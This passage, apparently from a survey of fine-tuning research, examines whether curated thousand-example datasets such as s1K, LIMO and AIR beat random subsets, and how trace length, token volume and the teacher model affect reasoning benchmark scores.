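The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs, so the uncertainty in the averages is smaller. The improvement is clearly real and appears on all four tests, including AIME 2025, whose questions the group couldn't have used when it built s1K. Its size depends heavily on which 30 questions are in the test, since the improvement is twice as large on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* also reports large differences between AIME years, with most models doing much worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams.

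Evaluation software can change a benchmark score almost as much as training does. Hochlehnert and colleagues got 22.2% on AIME 2024 for s1.1-7B with one program and 17.7% with another, using the same questions, hardware and seeds. The 4.5-point gap is two-thirds as large as the improvement they measured on that test after training, although they describe differences between programs as generally 1 to 2 points.

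The re-evaluation included no models trained on randomly selected examples, so it confirms the combined effect of the pool and the selection but can't separate the two. It also didn't include the 32-billion-parameter models from the s1 ablation. Hochlehnert and colleagues list LIMO's evaluation settings, which were temperature zero and one answer per question, but they did not re-evaluate LIMO either.

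Repeating the random comparison would have taken little compute relative to the full-pool run. Training on a thousand examples took about 7 GPU-hours, while training on the full pool of 59,029 took 394. If a single AIME score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 7 points, then by the formula behind Kirouane and Petrocheilos's estimates, reliably detecting a true gap of 13.3 points would take about six runs per arm. Training six models on s1K and six on new random samples would take about 84 GPU-hours, roughly a fifth of the time for the full-pool run.

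## Repeating the random comparison on other pools

### A second random thousand from the s1 pool

In *AIR*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) partly repeated the s1 comparison. They drew a new random sample of 1,000 from the same 59,000 questions and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on it with s1's recipe and evaluation code. They sampled by broad category (mathematics, science, crosswords and so on), apparently in the same proportions as s1K.

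They needed this baseline to test their selection rule, which uses the model's attention heads. An attention head is a component that determines which earlier tokens the model uses when it predicts the next one, and some heads mainly copy from earlier text.

1. Score every head in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by how reliably it copies the right token, and pick the top 5%.
2. Disable those heads by making them spread their attention evenly over all tokens.
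3. Measure how much worse the damaged model predicts each training example. If the loss of a text is the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token, then

   score = (loss of damaged model − loss of intact model) ÷ loss of intact model.

4. Within each category, keep the highest-scoring examples until the category has as many as in s1K.

The idea is that if the damaged model predicts an example badly, that example requires a lot of looking back at earlier steps, which multi-step reasoning depends on. The group trained on each selected set twice, once with Gemini's traces and once with DeepSeek-R1's. The AIME columns below show the number of questions answered correctly out of 30, converted from the group's percentages.

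| Traces | Training set | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Random | 9 | 6 | 90.4 | 51.0 |
| Gemini | s1K | 15 | 8 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Gemini | AIR | 15 | 7 | 90.8 | 55.0 |
| R1 | Random | 15 | 11 | 94.8 | 58.6 |
| R1 | s1K | 17 | 15 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| R1 | AIR | 17 | 15 | 95.2 | 66.7 |

The s1 group's own random set led to 11 correct answers on AIME 2024, and this one led to 9, so an unlucky draw is now a less likely explanation for s1K's lead. The AIME 2025 results are better evidence because s1K predates that exam. Across both exams, s1K beat the random set by 8 questions out of 60 with Gemini's traces and by 6 with R1's. Its advantage on MATH500 disappeared with R1's traces.

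Each result still comes from a single model answering each question once. The comparison also adds only one new random set, since the scores Liu and colleagues list for s1's other baselines (random, longest and diverse) match the published s1 figures exactly.

The paper describes AIR with R1's traces as better than s1K on all four tests, but the two AIME scores are ties and the MATH500 gap is four questions. AIR did about as well as s1K overall, even though it has no step to ensure variety within a category and its questions are more alike than s1K's. Only 42% of AIR's questions have purely numerical answers, compared with 54% of s1K's, so similarity to AIME's answer format probably doesn't explain much of the gain. But AIR takes its category quotas from s1K, so it inherits part of the curation it is meant to replace.

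The group also used the score to rank steps within each s1K trace and gave the top 20% double weight during training. This raised the average over AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond from 70.6% to 76.0%. Doubling the weight of a random 20% of steps gave 70.8%, so uneven weighting alone doesn't explain the gain. However, the group chose these settings because they scored best on the same three tests.

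### A thousand examples from two filtered pools

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, selected 1,000 examples from each of two pools whose traces came from DeepSeek-R1. OpenThoughts-Math contains 56,370 mathematics questions, and M23K contains 23,493 medical multiple-choice questions. The builders of both pools had already filtered for difficulty and removed traces with wrong answers.

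The selection rule uses only the start of each trace. A reasoning model usually begins by restating the problem, and Jin and colleagues argue that this opening already shows how hard the problem is.

1. Add random noise to the starting model's parameters until its loss on the first 100 tokens of the traces is two to three times the normal value. A high loss under noise marks a problem as difficult.
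2. Within each source, divide the examples into two clusters by this loss and discard the easier cluster.
3. Give harder sources more places. If a is a source's average loss under noise, b is the average increase that the noise caused, and d = √(ab), then the source's share of the places is proportional to e^d.
4. Take a model that someone has already fine-tuned on such data, and note the direction in which fine-tuning moved its parameters. Build a series of models that lie further and further along that direction.
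5. Measure each example's loss on its first 1,000 tokens under every model in the series. Group examples with similar patterns of loss into clusters, with about one cluster for every four places.
6. From each cluster, take the four examples whose loss rises most between the first and last models in the series.

The first three steps select for difficulty, and the fifth selects for diversity. The sixth favours examples that the model predicts well only if its parameters barely change. The paper calls these examples "brittle".

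According to a theorem meant to justify the clustering, examples with similar losses have similar gradients along the fine-tuning direction. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the parameters. The guarantee is weak. If G is the largest gradient difference that the paper's assumptions allow, the theorem permits a difference of at least G/√2, or 71% of G, between two examples whose losses are identical under every model.

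The rule also depends on a model that has already been fine-tuned, which for the medical data was one trained on the entire pool. The 91% saving in tokens that the paper reports on the mathematics pool covers only the scoring of examples. Anyone starting from scratch would have to train on a large dataset before choosing the small one.

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 43.9% over four competition tests after training on the selected thousand examples and 43.1% after training on a random thousand, a difference of 0.8 points. The reported spreads are 2.1 and 3.2 points. If these are standard deviations between evaluation runs, the difference is smaller than its standard error. On MATH500, the largest of the four tests, the random set scored 0.9 points higher.

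The medical results are stronger. The table gives averages over ten tests for the same Qwen model.

| Examples | Random (%) | Selected (%) | Selection gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 1.4 |
| 750 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 2.6 |
| 2,000 | 55.7 | 58.0 | 2.3 |

The gain appears at every size, and 250 selected examples did as well as 2,000 random ones. With 1,000 examples, nearly half of the gain comes from two versions of one test, MedBullets, where the selected set led by 6.6 and 5.7 points.

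The group doesn't report how many random subsets it drew, but one of its ablations gives a rough idea of how much the random score might vary. The ablation removes the parts of the rule one by one until the selection must be nearly random. That last version scored 54.1%, one point below the random baseline. The reported spread for the baseline is only 0.1 points, so it presumably reflects repeated evaluation and not variation between subsets and training runs. A gain of 2.6 points is probably real, but a gain of 0.8 is almost no evidence of an improvement.

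### Diversity and difficulty in a general pool

Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, compared more kinds of selection than either of these groups. (They are a team at Meta, separate from the Li and colleagues who scrambled reasoning traces.) Their questions came from NaturalReasoning, a collection of 2.8 million challenging questions across many subjects, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subsets chosen at random or by one of these rules:

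- Topic diversity: about 850 examples from each of 12 fields.
- Embedding diversity: equal sampling from clusters of questions with similar meanings.
- Strategy diversity: a Llama model lists the strategies in each trace, such as backtracking or checking, and the rule favours traces with five to eight different ones.
- Length: an example with a trace of l tokens stays with probability (l/5,000)^2.5, so a trace half as long is less than a fifth as likely to stay.
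- Model disagreement: R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write long traces, give different answers to the question.

The table gives the difference from a random subset of equal size, averaged over MATH500, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The last two are broad knowledge and reasoning tests with about 12,000 and 26,500 questions. A dash marks a combination missing from the results.

| Rule | Llama, 10,000 | Llama, 100,000 | Llama, 500,000 | Qwen, 10,000 | Qwen, 100,000 | Qwen, 500,000 |
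|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic diversity | −4.0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Embedding diversity | −0.7 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Strategy diversity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Length | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |
| Model disagreement | 1.2 | 1.6 | −1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |

No rule beat random selection by more than 1.6 points. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on 10,000 random examples raised its average score by 5.5 points, about eight times the further gain from using the best rule instead.

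Each size has only one random score, but another result makes the small gain from disagreement more credible. Li and colleagues also trained the Llama model on 10,000 questions on which R1 and Llama-3.3-70B agreed, and it scored 0.6 points below random. A random subset contains both kinds of question, so its score should fall between the two, as it does. The drop at 500,000 is harder to interpret because two of the four scores there are identical to those at 100,000, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

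Selecting for topic diversity hurt performance, just as the s1 set chosen only for diversity had scored badly on AIME. That set may have contained too little competition mathematics. This explanation works less well here, because the topic-balanced set also lost 3.4 points on SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines. Li and colleagues suggest that the pool concentrates on a few topics. If so, equal quotas would draw most of the examples from fields where the pool has few questions, and perhaps poorer ones.

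Their main results include no selection rule at 1,000 examples, but they also trained the Llama model on a random thousand from their pool, on s1K and on LIMO, all with R1 as the teacher. The random thousand averaged 44.7%, s1K 44.9% and LIMO 42.4%. The three sets come from different pools, and three of the four tests favour a general pool over a mathematical one, so the differences can't be attributed to selection. The results do show that a random thousand from a good pool can match a well-known curated set. On MATH500, s1K still led by 1.6 points.

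### Instruction data

Selection rules do worse against random subsets on ordinary instruction data, which consists mostly of short requests and answers. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia and colleagues (2024) used two pools of around a million examples each to test methods that select examples using a model's scores. Nearly all the methods failed to beat random selection by a meaningful margin.

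In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same for single filters on a smaller pool. They merged 30,000 examples from each of three instruction datasets and trained three small models on subsets of the pool. The scores are averages over tests of science, school mathematics, varied reasoning and general knowledge.

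| Training set | Llama3.2-1B (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90,000 | 17.9 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| Random subset | 18.8 | 39.4 | 45.0 |
| Similar activity in the model to test questions (MONA) | 18.2 | 39.1 | 46.2 |
| Variety of tasks requested | 18.3 | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| Variety of wording | 18.3 | 38.1 | 41.0 |
| Variation in the model's uncertainty | 15.1 | 35.0 | 43.5 |
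| Instruction-following difficulty | 15.0 | 31.9 | 31.3 |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 12.8 | 33.1 | 43.7 |
| Best recipe from the search | 19.7 | 42.2 | 49.1 |

The single filters did worse than random selection in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the best of them gained only 1.2 points. Selecting for difficulty cut the 3-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 64.6% to 21.2%. The sizes compared aren't strictly equal, because Wu and colleagues used a check on the 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide how many examples each filter keeps. They don't say how many random draws they made.

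The last row comes from AutoSelection, a program that searches for a good sequence of filters. It runs a sequence, trains a model on the remaining examples, tests the model, and uses the results to propose the next sequence. After 15 rounds, it returns the sequence with the highest score. One sequence it returned selects for varied wording, then for similarity to the tests, then removes near-duplicates and draws at random from the rest.

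The search beat the random subset by 0.9, 2.8 and 4.1 points, but its winner was selected on the same four tests used to report those gains. When the group ran one winning recipe for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three seeds for the final draw, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If 15 equally good recipes varied by that much, the best would score about 0.8 points above their average, which is nearly the whole gain for the Llama model. The three seeds averaged 41.6%, compared with 42.2% in the table, so the selected score seems slightly inflated.

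Luck doesn't explain all of AutoSelection's advantage, however. Searching among random recipes with a reportedly matched budget did worse than a plain random subset on two of the three models. AutoSelection's subsets also beat the random ones by about 2 to 4 points on two graph-reasoning tests that weren't used in the search. On those tests, the full pool matched or beat AutoSelection's subsets on the Llama model and did nearly as well on the largest model.

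### What predicts a gain

The table collects the differences from random selection, averaged over each study's tests.

| Study and pool | Examples | Starting model | Random subsets | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: s1 pool, Gemini traces | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Apparently one | s1K 8.6; AIR 6.9 |
| Liu and colleagues: s1 pool, R1 traces | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Apparently one | s1K 5.4; AIR 7.1 |
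| Jin and colleagues: OpenThoughts-Math | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Not stated | 0.8 |
| Jin and colleagues: M23K | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Not stated | 2.6 |
| Jin and colleagues: M23K | 1,000 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Not stated | 2.8 |
| Li and colleagues: NaturalThoughts | 10,000 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | One score reported | −4.0 to 1.2 |
| Li and colleagues: NaturalThoughts | 10,000 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | One score reported | 0.4 to 0.7 |
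| Wu and colleagues: instruction pool, single filters | Set for each filter | Three small models | Not stated | −13.7 to 1.2 |

The two AIME exams, with 60 questions between them, make up half of each average on the s1 pool, where the gains look exceptional. On MATH500 and GPQA Diamond alone, s1K beats the random set by an average of 3.9 points with Gemini's traces and 0.8 with R1's. These gains are much closer to those in the other studies.

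Selection should help more in a pool with more poor examples, and the results roughly fit. In the s1 pool, a Qwen model could already solve more than half of the correctly formatted questions, and a random thousand includes them in proportion. OpenThoughts-Math had removed such questions in advance, and the gain there was close to zero, as it was for the Greek traces ranked by structure. The medical pool fits less well, because selection still gained 2.6 points there even though every question that either of two Qwen models answered correctly had been removed. The single filters on instruction data also show that a bad selection rule can fail even in a noisy pool. None of these studies tested the idea directly by applying one rule to the same pool before and after cleaning.

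Subset size must matter eventually, because every selection method gives the same subset once it includes the whole pool. Within the sizes tested, the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that the advantage of strategy diversity over random selection narrows as the data grow, but it shrank on Qwen and grew slightly on Llama. On the medical pool, the gain from selection was larger at 2,000 examples than at 250. Small subset size alone probably doesn't make selection valuable.

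There is better evidence that similarity to the test matters. Li and colleagues retrieved the 10,000 questions in their own pool that were most similar to those in LIMO, which are all mathematical. Compared with a random 10,000, this set raised the Llama model's MATH500 score by 3.4 points, more than any other rule did at that size. It also lowered GPQA Diamond by 2.3 points and SuperGPQA by 1.1, so the average over the four tests didn't change. Restricting the disagreement set to questions with short reference answers, which resemble those in mathematics tests, had a similar effect. MATH500 rose by about a point at both sizes tested, while GPQA Diamond and SuperGPQA fell.

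MONA, the filter that looks for examples resembling the test questions, raised the 3-billion-parameter model's school-mathematics score by 6 points but lowered the Llama model's by almost 4. When matching works, it can help someone who cares about one kind of test. But the gain then depends on which tests the group reports, and a paper that reports only competition mathematics scores can't show what the model loses on other tasks.

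### Selectors tested by their inventors

Most evidence for selection comes from groups proposing a selector, and they nearly always report that it beats random selection. This is probably partly because a selector that only matches random selection seldom becomes a paper. The experiments also favour the new selector, because it has settings to adjust and random selection has none. Jin and colleagues compared several token limits and cluster sizes by accuracy, apparently on the medical tests they report, and used values that did well. AutoSelection has the same advantage by design, since the test scores guide its search.

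Older selection methods do much worse as baselines in other groups' papers than in the papers that introduced them. In the mathematics experiment by Jin and colleagues, three of the four rival methods scored below random selection. One picks the examples whose loss falls most during fine-tuning, another picks those of medium perplexity, and the third groups examples by how their loss changes during training. The difficulty and uncertainty filters in the instruction-data study did worse than random selection on all three models. The tables don't show whether the methods' original gains fail to carry over to new pools or groups put less effort into a rival's method than into their own.

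In the AIR experiments, s1K's lead over the random set is better evidence than AIR's own lead, in that the group reporting both would have preferred AIR to win.

The medical experiments include a similar case, m1k, a set of 1,000 examples that another group chose from M23K by using language models to filter for difficulty and diversity, much as in s1K. On Qwen, m1k beat the 1,000 random examples by 1.5 points. On Llama, its average was 1.6 points below random, but only because it scored 32% on one test, PubMedQA, where other sets scored between 61% and 76%. A score that low looks more like a failure to answer in the expected form than a lack of medical knowledge. Over the other nine tests, m1k beat random selection by 1.7 points and tied with the new selection rule that Jin and colleagues proposed.

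## Trace length and token volume

Nearly all the experiments so far compare subsets with the same number of examples, but not necessarily the same amount of text. Token volume, the number of training tokens in a dataset, varies by a factor of about 12 among the best-known small sets.

### Tokens in the thousand-example sets

LIMA is the smallest of these sets, and Zhou et al. put it at about 750,000 tokens. Its 200 wikiHow articles make up more than half of the response text.

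Xiao and colleagues counted the tokens in s1K and in both versions of LIMO. Multiplying each count by the number of epochs gives the total number of tokens each model saw in training.

| Dataset | Examples | Tokens (millions) | Tokens per example | Epochs | Tokens seen in training (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | 0.75 | 750 | 5 to 10 | 4 to 8 |
| s1K | 1,000 | 4.5 | 4,510 | 5 | 23 |
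| LIMO, first version | 817 | 5.1 | 6,296 | – | – |
| LIMO, revised version | 800 | 8.9 | 11,084 | 15 | 133 |

The figure of 15 epochs comes from the revised LIMO paper. With 15 epochs, the first version would total 77 million tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues give a slightly higher count for s1K, 4.7 million tokens.

The revised LIMO set has the fewest examples, but its model trained on at least 17 times as many tokens as LIMA. When Ye and colleagues replaced their 817 examples with 800 new ones, they also raised the token volume by 72%. The extra text may therefore account for part of any difference in score between the two versions.

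The number of tokens seen in training is also an imperfect measure of how much a model was trained. A model's parameters change once per batch, and LIMA used batches of 32 examples, s1K 16 and the revised LIMO 64. The number of updates was fairly similar across the runs, at roughly 160 to 310 for LIMA, 315 for s1K and 190 for the revised LIMO. But each LIMO update drew on about 700,000 tokens, compared with 72,000 for s1K and 24,000 for LIMA. More text per update mainly makes each change less noisy, so a model trained on 17 times as many tokens doesn't necessarily learn 17 times as much. Later epochs also repeat text the model has already seen.

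### How length can raise a score

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict every response token, so an 11,000-token trace provides 11,000 training targets, compared with 700 for a 700-token answer. A trace that contains 20 self-checks also gives the model 20 demonstrations of checking in a single example.

Longer traces can also help by teaching the model to write longer answers at test time, which gives it more room to try an approach, find the mistake and start again. Xiao and colleagues tested the public s1K and LIMO models under the same conditions, with eight attempts per question.

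| Training set | Tokens per training example | Tokens per AIME 2024 answer | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | – | 954 | 15.8 | 47.0 |
| s1K | 4,510 | 6,646 | 37.9 | 60.7 |
| LIMO, first version | 6,296 | 12,497 | 56.7 | 67.2 |
| LIMO, revised version | 11,084 | 13,896 | 66.3 | 70.2 |

Longer training examples go with longer answers and higher scores in every row of the table. The questions and teachers also change from row to row, so the table can't show that length caused the improvement. Still, length could explain LIMO's lead over s1K, and it would have to be ruled out before crediting that lead to better-chosen questions.

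The link between training length and answer length depends on the traces being complete. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on s1K with every example cut off after 4,096 tokens, which shortened 74% of them. The AIME 2024 score fell from 50% to 30%, or six fewer correct answers, and the model's average thinking on that test rose from 6,984 to 20,721 tokens. Most of the shortened examples had lost their final answers, so the model had seen few demonstrations of how to stop. The MATH500 score fell by only one point. The 20-point drop on AIME can't be attributed to the smaller amount of text alone, because the cut also removed the ends of the traces.

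Length can affect chat models' scores in a third way, since judges may prefer an answer just for being longer. Reasoning benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because they check only the final answer.

### The longest thousand responses

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tested length as a selection rule for chat data. Their main pool was Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses by an OpenAI model, and they simply kept the 1,000 examples with the longest responses. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on these and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on

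- LIMA,
- all of Alpaca, and
- the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 rated highest, a selection method called AlpaGasus.

GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to 1,030 new instructions. It preferred the answer from the model trained on the longest responses 46.3% of the time, preferred the LIMA model's answer 28.3% of the time, and called the rest ties. Most of the long examples would have failed AlpaGasus's original filter, which required a GPT-3.5 rating of 4.5 out of 5, because they typically scored 3.5.

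GPT-4 might just have rewarded long answers, so the group ran several checks.

- Google's PaLM-2 judged the answers as well.
- The group stopped the Alpaca and AlpaGasus models from ending an answer before the 150th token, which brought their answers to about the same length.
- With Mistral-7B as the starting model, the group used prompts to equalise lengths. In one comparison, the model trained on the longest responses averaged 184 tokens and the full-Alpaca model 197.
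- People compared the model trained on the longest responses with the full-Alpaca model and were told to ignore length. They gave 425 judgements.

The model fine-tuned on the longest responses won every comparison, with 71% of the human judgements. Forcing a model to keep writing is a poor way to control for answer length, because whatever it adds after its natural ending is likely to be padding. Using the prompt to equalise length is better, and in that test the model won with slightly shorter answers than its rival. The researchers also doubled the limit on answer length, which made the average answer of their best Llama-2-7B model 38% longer without improving its win rate. This is weak evidence about how judges respond to length, because a higher limit affects only answers that had reached the old one, and in many of those the model had probably failed to stop.

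None of the length controls involved LIMA, but a control was less necessary in that comparison because the two models wrote answers of similar length. LIMA lost even though its training responses were more than twice as long and it had over twice the token volume. This is fairly good evidence that volume alone does not decide the outcome.

The results on AlpacaEval 2.0 are less consistent. This benchmark measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates below are for models from 2023.

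| Training set | Llama-2-7B (%) | Llama-2-13B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 2.74 | 3.90 | 3.42 |
| 1,000 rated highest by GPT-3.5 | 2.69 | 4.87 | 4.91 |
| LIMA | 2.74 | 5.64 | 6.76 |
| 1,000 longest | 3.16 | 4.80 | 7.13 |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 6.00 | 8.44 | 11.74 |

On the 13-billion-parameter model, the longest responses did worse than both rival sets of a thousand examples. In a second pool, Evol-Instruct, they did slightly worse than the examples GPT-3.5 selected, at 4.09% against 4.32%. Zhao and colleagues write that length "can consistently outperform" the other methods, a claim that fits their head-to-head results better than these scores.

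The change in the last row had a much larger effect than any choice of examples. GPT-3.5 criticised each of the 1,000 longest responses and then wrote a better version. This nearly doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate, although its answers became slightly shorter on average. The text of the responses evidently mattered more than the selection of instructions by response length.

Multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning have no judge who could favour long answers. On these tests, fine-tuning on LIMA raised Llama-2-7B's average from 53.1% to 55.9%, while fine-tuning on the longest Alpaca responses or on the examples selected with GPT-3.5 added only about a point. The ranking of LIMA and the longest responses therefore depends on whether a test measures correctness or a judge's preference.

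The main comparisons don't include a random thousand examples from Alpaca, so they can't measure the gain from selection. On Mistral-7B, a thousand examples chosen by either length or rating beat the full 52,000, but a random thousand might have done so too.

### Long and short traces at the same token volume

In *Z1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied the length of reasoning traces while holding the total number of tokens fixed. From a pool of 107,000 programming problems with traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, they built one subset by taking the longest traces first until they reached 74 million tokens, and another by taking the shortest first up to the same total. They also drew random subsets of about 16,000 and 64,000 examples, and the larger one also contained 74 million tokens.

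The starting model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model that averages 46.1% on the three tests below. LiveCodeBench consists of 880 contest programming problems.

| | Random 16,000 | Random 64,000 | Longest first | Shortest first | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 16,000 | 64,000 | 33,000 | 90,000 | 107,000 |
| Tokens (millions) | 19 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 124 |
| Mean trace (tokens) | 1,157 | 1,156 | 2,216 | 807 | 1,159 |
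| GPQA Diamond (%) | 40.9 | 41.9 | 42.4 | 39.4 | 47.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (%) | 32.2 | 34.1 | 32.7 | 34.1 | 35.3 |
| MATH500 (%) | 72.4 | 74.4 | 77.2 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| Average (%) | 48.5 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 49.1 | 53.1 |
| Mean thinking at test time (tokens) | 1,236 | 1,390 | 1,617 | 1,257 | 1,507 |

When the training sets contained the same total number of tokens, the model trained on the longest traces used 29% more thinking tokens than the one trained on the shortest.

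The effect on accuracy is much less clear. Yu and colleagues stress the "critical role" of trace length and report a 1.7-point gap between the longest and shortest traces. The longest traces beat the random subset with equal tokens by only 0.6 points on average. They were ahead by 2.8 points on MATH500 and by one question on GPQA Diamond, but behind by 1.4 points on LiveCodeBench. Each model answered every question once, so none of these differences is very reliable.

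Selecting the longest traces would have looked more effective in the usual comparison, which matches subsets by number of examples. A random subset of the same size, 33,000 examples, would contain only about half as many tokens as the longest-first subset. The group didn't train on such a subset, but interpolating between the two random subsets on a logarithmic scale gives an expected score of about 49.3%. The longest-first subset scores about 1.4 points higher, more than twice its gain at equal tokens. The differences are too small and noisy for the exact ratio to be reliable, but they illustrate how a comparison matched only on examples can attribute the effect of extra text to selection.

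Because the training sets were matched on tokens and the batch size was fixed at 128 examples, the longest-first model made only about half as many updates as the model trained on the random 64,000. It still did about as well, and might have done better with an equal number of updates. Thinking at test time was also capped at about 4,096 tokens, which may have hurt the model with the longest answers most. Traces averaging about 2,200 tokens are long only for this pool, since the average example in s1K is twice that length.

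### Pruned traces

Models trained on Xiao and colleagues' pruned versions of s1K and LIMO did at least as well as those trained on the originals, which suggests that more text does not always help, though the cuts were small. Pruning removed 4% of the training tokens from s1K, 9% from the first LIMO set and 5% from the revised one. The models' AIME answers shrank by more, 29%, 15% and 12% respectively, so answer length evidently depends on more than the average length of the training examples.

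For s1K, the group also compared ways of choosing which steps to cut. One version removed randomly chosen steps that verify, try another method or correct an error. Another, based on the earlier SPIRIT method, used perplexity to remove steps of any kind, including those that advance the solution. All three pruned versions keep the same 1,000 questions and have nearly equal token volume.

| Version of s1K | Training tokens (millions) | AIME 2024 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Tokens per AIME answer |
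|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 4.51 | 37.9 | 80.9 | 60.7 | 6,646 |
| Random removal of checking steps | 4.31 | 36.7 | 81.3 | 58.1 | 4,807 |
| SPIRIT | 4.32 | 37.1 | 81.3 | 60.1 | 4,906 |
| Xiao and colleagues' rule | 4.31 | 42.1 | 83.1 | 61.6 | 4,716 |

This is the closest to a matched comparison among the experiments on s1K, although it selects steps within a trace instead of whole examples. With the same questions and token count, choosing steps by importance beat removing them at random by an average of 3.6 points. Random removal scored about the same as no removal on AIME and AMC, and 2.6 points lower on GPQA.

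The 3.6-point lead probably overstates the rule's benefit. An appendix lists 4.31 million training tokens for the pruned s1K model on AIME and AMC but 4.39 million on GPQA, and the counts for the pruned LIMO sets also differ between tests. The group built versions with different amounts of pruning and apparently reports different versions for different tests. If it chose the best-scoring version for each test, part of the lead comes from that choice.

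It is also unclear how much of the drop in answer length comes from pruning. The answers became about 2,000 tokens shorter whichever steps the group removed. The group had not trained the unpruned model itself, so a difference in training setup could have shortened the answers of all three pruned models. Retraining on the unpruned s1K with the same setup would settle this.

On the first LIMO set, removing the least important 20% to 30% of the checking steps gave the best AIME scores, and heavier pruning eventually lowered accuracy. The reduction in answer length depended on the starting model. For Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, pruning the LIMO traces changed the length of AIME answers by less than 4%.

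### A random subset matched for length

To separate length from the rest of a selection rule, a team could build a second random subset. For each curated example, it would draw at random from the pool another example with a trace of nearly the same length. The two subsets would then match in examples, tokens and the whole distribution of lengths. The selection gain splits into two parts:

selection gain = [score(curated) − score(length-matched random)] + [score(length-matched random) − score(random)].

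The first bracket measures the effect of the other criteria, and the second measures the effect of longer traces. Matching only the total token count would be a weaker control, because a few very long traces can offset many short ones.

Yu and colleagues' random sample of 64,000 examples comes close to a length-matched control, but it matches only the total number of tokens, and the subset they compare it with was chosen for length alone. Xiao and colleagues' random pruning matches both the questions and the number of tokens, but it doesn't test the choice of questions. Neither experiment shows how much of the advantage of 1,000 curated examples would remain over 1,000 random examples of matching length.

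Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 ablation has no random set matched to s1K in total tokens. The average trace in the pool has 3,600 tokens and the average s1K example has 4,500 to 4,700, so their 1,000 random examples probably contained about a fifth less text than s1K. A random set of roughly 1,300 examples would have had the same volume. This difference is unlikely to explain most of s1K's 13-point lead over the random set on AIME, especially since the 1,000 longest traces did no better there than the random ones. On GPQA Diamond, the longest traces beat even s1K, so length could account for the whole gain from selection.

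Trace length also varies with subject, which complicates the control. In the s1 pool, traces average 4,700 tokens for AIME problems, 1,200 for standardised-test questions and 700 for crossword puzzles. A length-matched random subset would therefore contain more competition mathematics and fewer crosswords than an ordinary random draw, and the second bracket would include some of the benefit of that change in subject mix. Drawing each match from the same source as the curated example would remove most of this problem.

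Longer traces may also explain some of the gains in larger experiments. Guha and colleagues matched their runs only on the number of examples, so some of the gain from their length filter for mathematics questions may come from extra tokens. In the NaturalThoughts experiments at Meta, sampling by length alone helped a Llama model about as much as favouring traces with many different strategies. Traces that use five to eight strategies are rarely short, so favouring them may have helped mostly by selecting long traces.

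## How much comes from the teacher model

A dataset builder selecting for long traces can choose only from those the teacher model has written. The teacher also determines the approach in each trace, where checks occur, and how the answer is laid out. Changing the teacher therefore changes almost every word the student model learns from, even if the questions stay the same.

### What a thousand traces pass on

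Researchers call a rule for choosing what to do next a policy. A language model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole trace. Write π_T(y | x) for the probability that the teacher answers question x with trace y, and π_θ(y | x) for the same probability under the model in training, often called the student. Averaged over the teacher's possible traces, supervised fine-tuning minimises

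−Σ π_T(y | x) log π_θ(y | x) = H(π_T) + KL(π_T ‖ π_θ),

where the sum runs over all traces y. The entropy H measures how unpredictable the teacher is, and training the student can't change it. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the student's policy is from the teacher's, and reaches zero only when the two are identical. Training therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's whole way of working, including parts that have nothing to do with the final answer.

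A thousand traces are a small sample of the teacher's policy, but each one contains thousands of the teacher's decisions about what to write next. When the teacher is DeepSeek-R1, that policy came from reinforcement learning on millions of samples, according to Muennighoff and colleagues. The student learns from the results of that training without repeating it.

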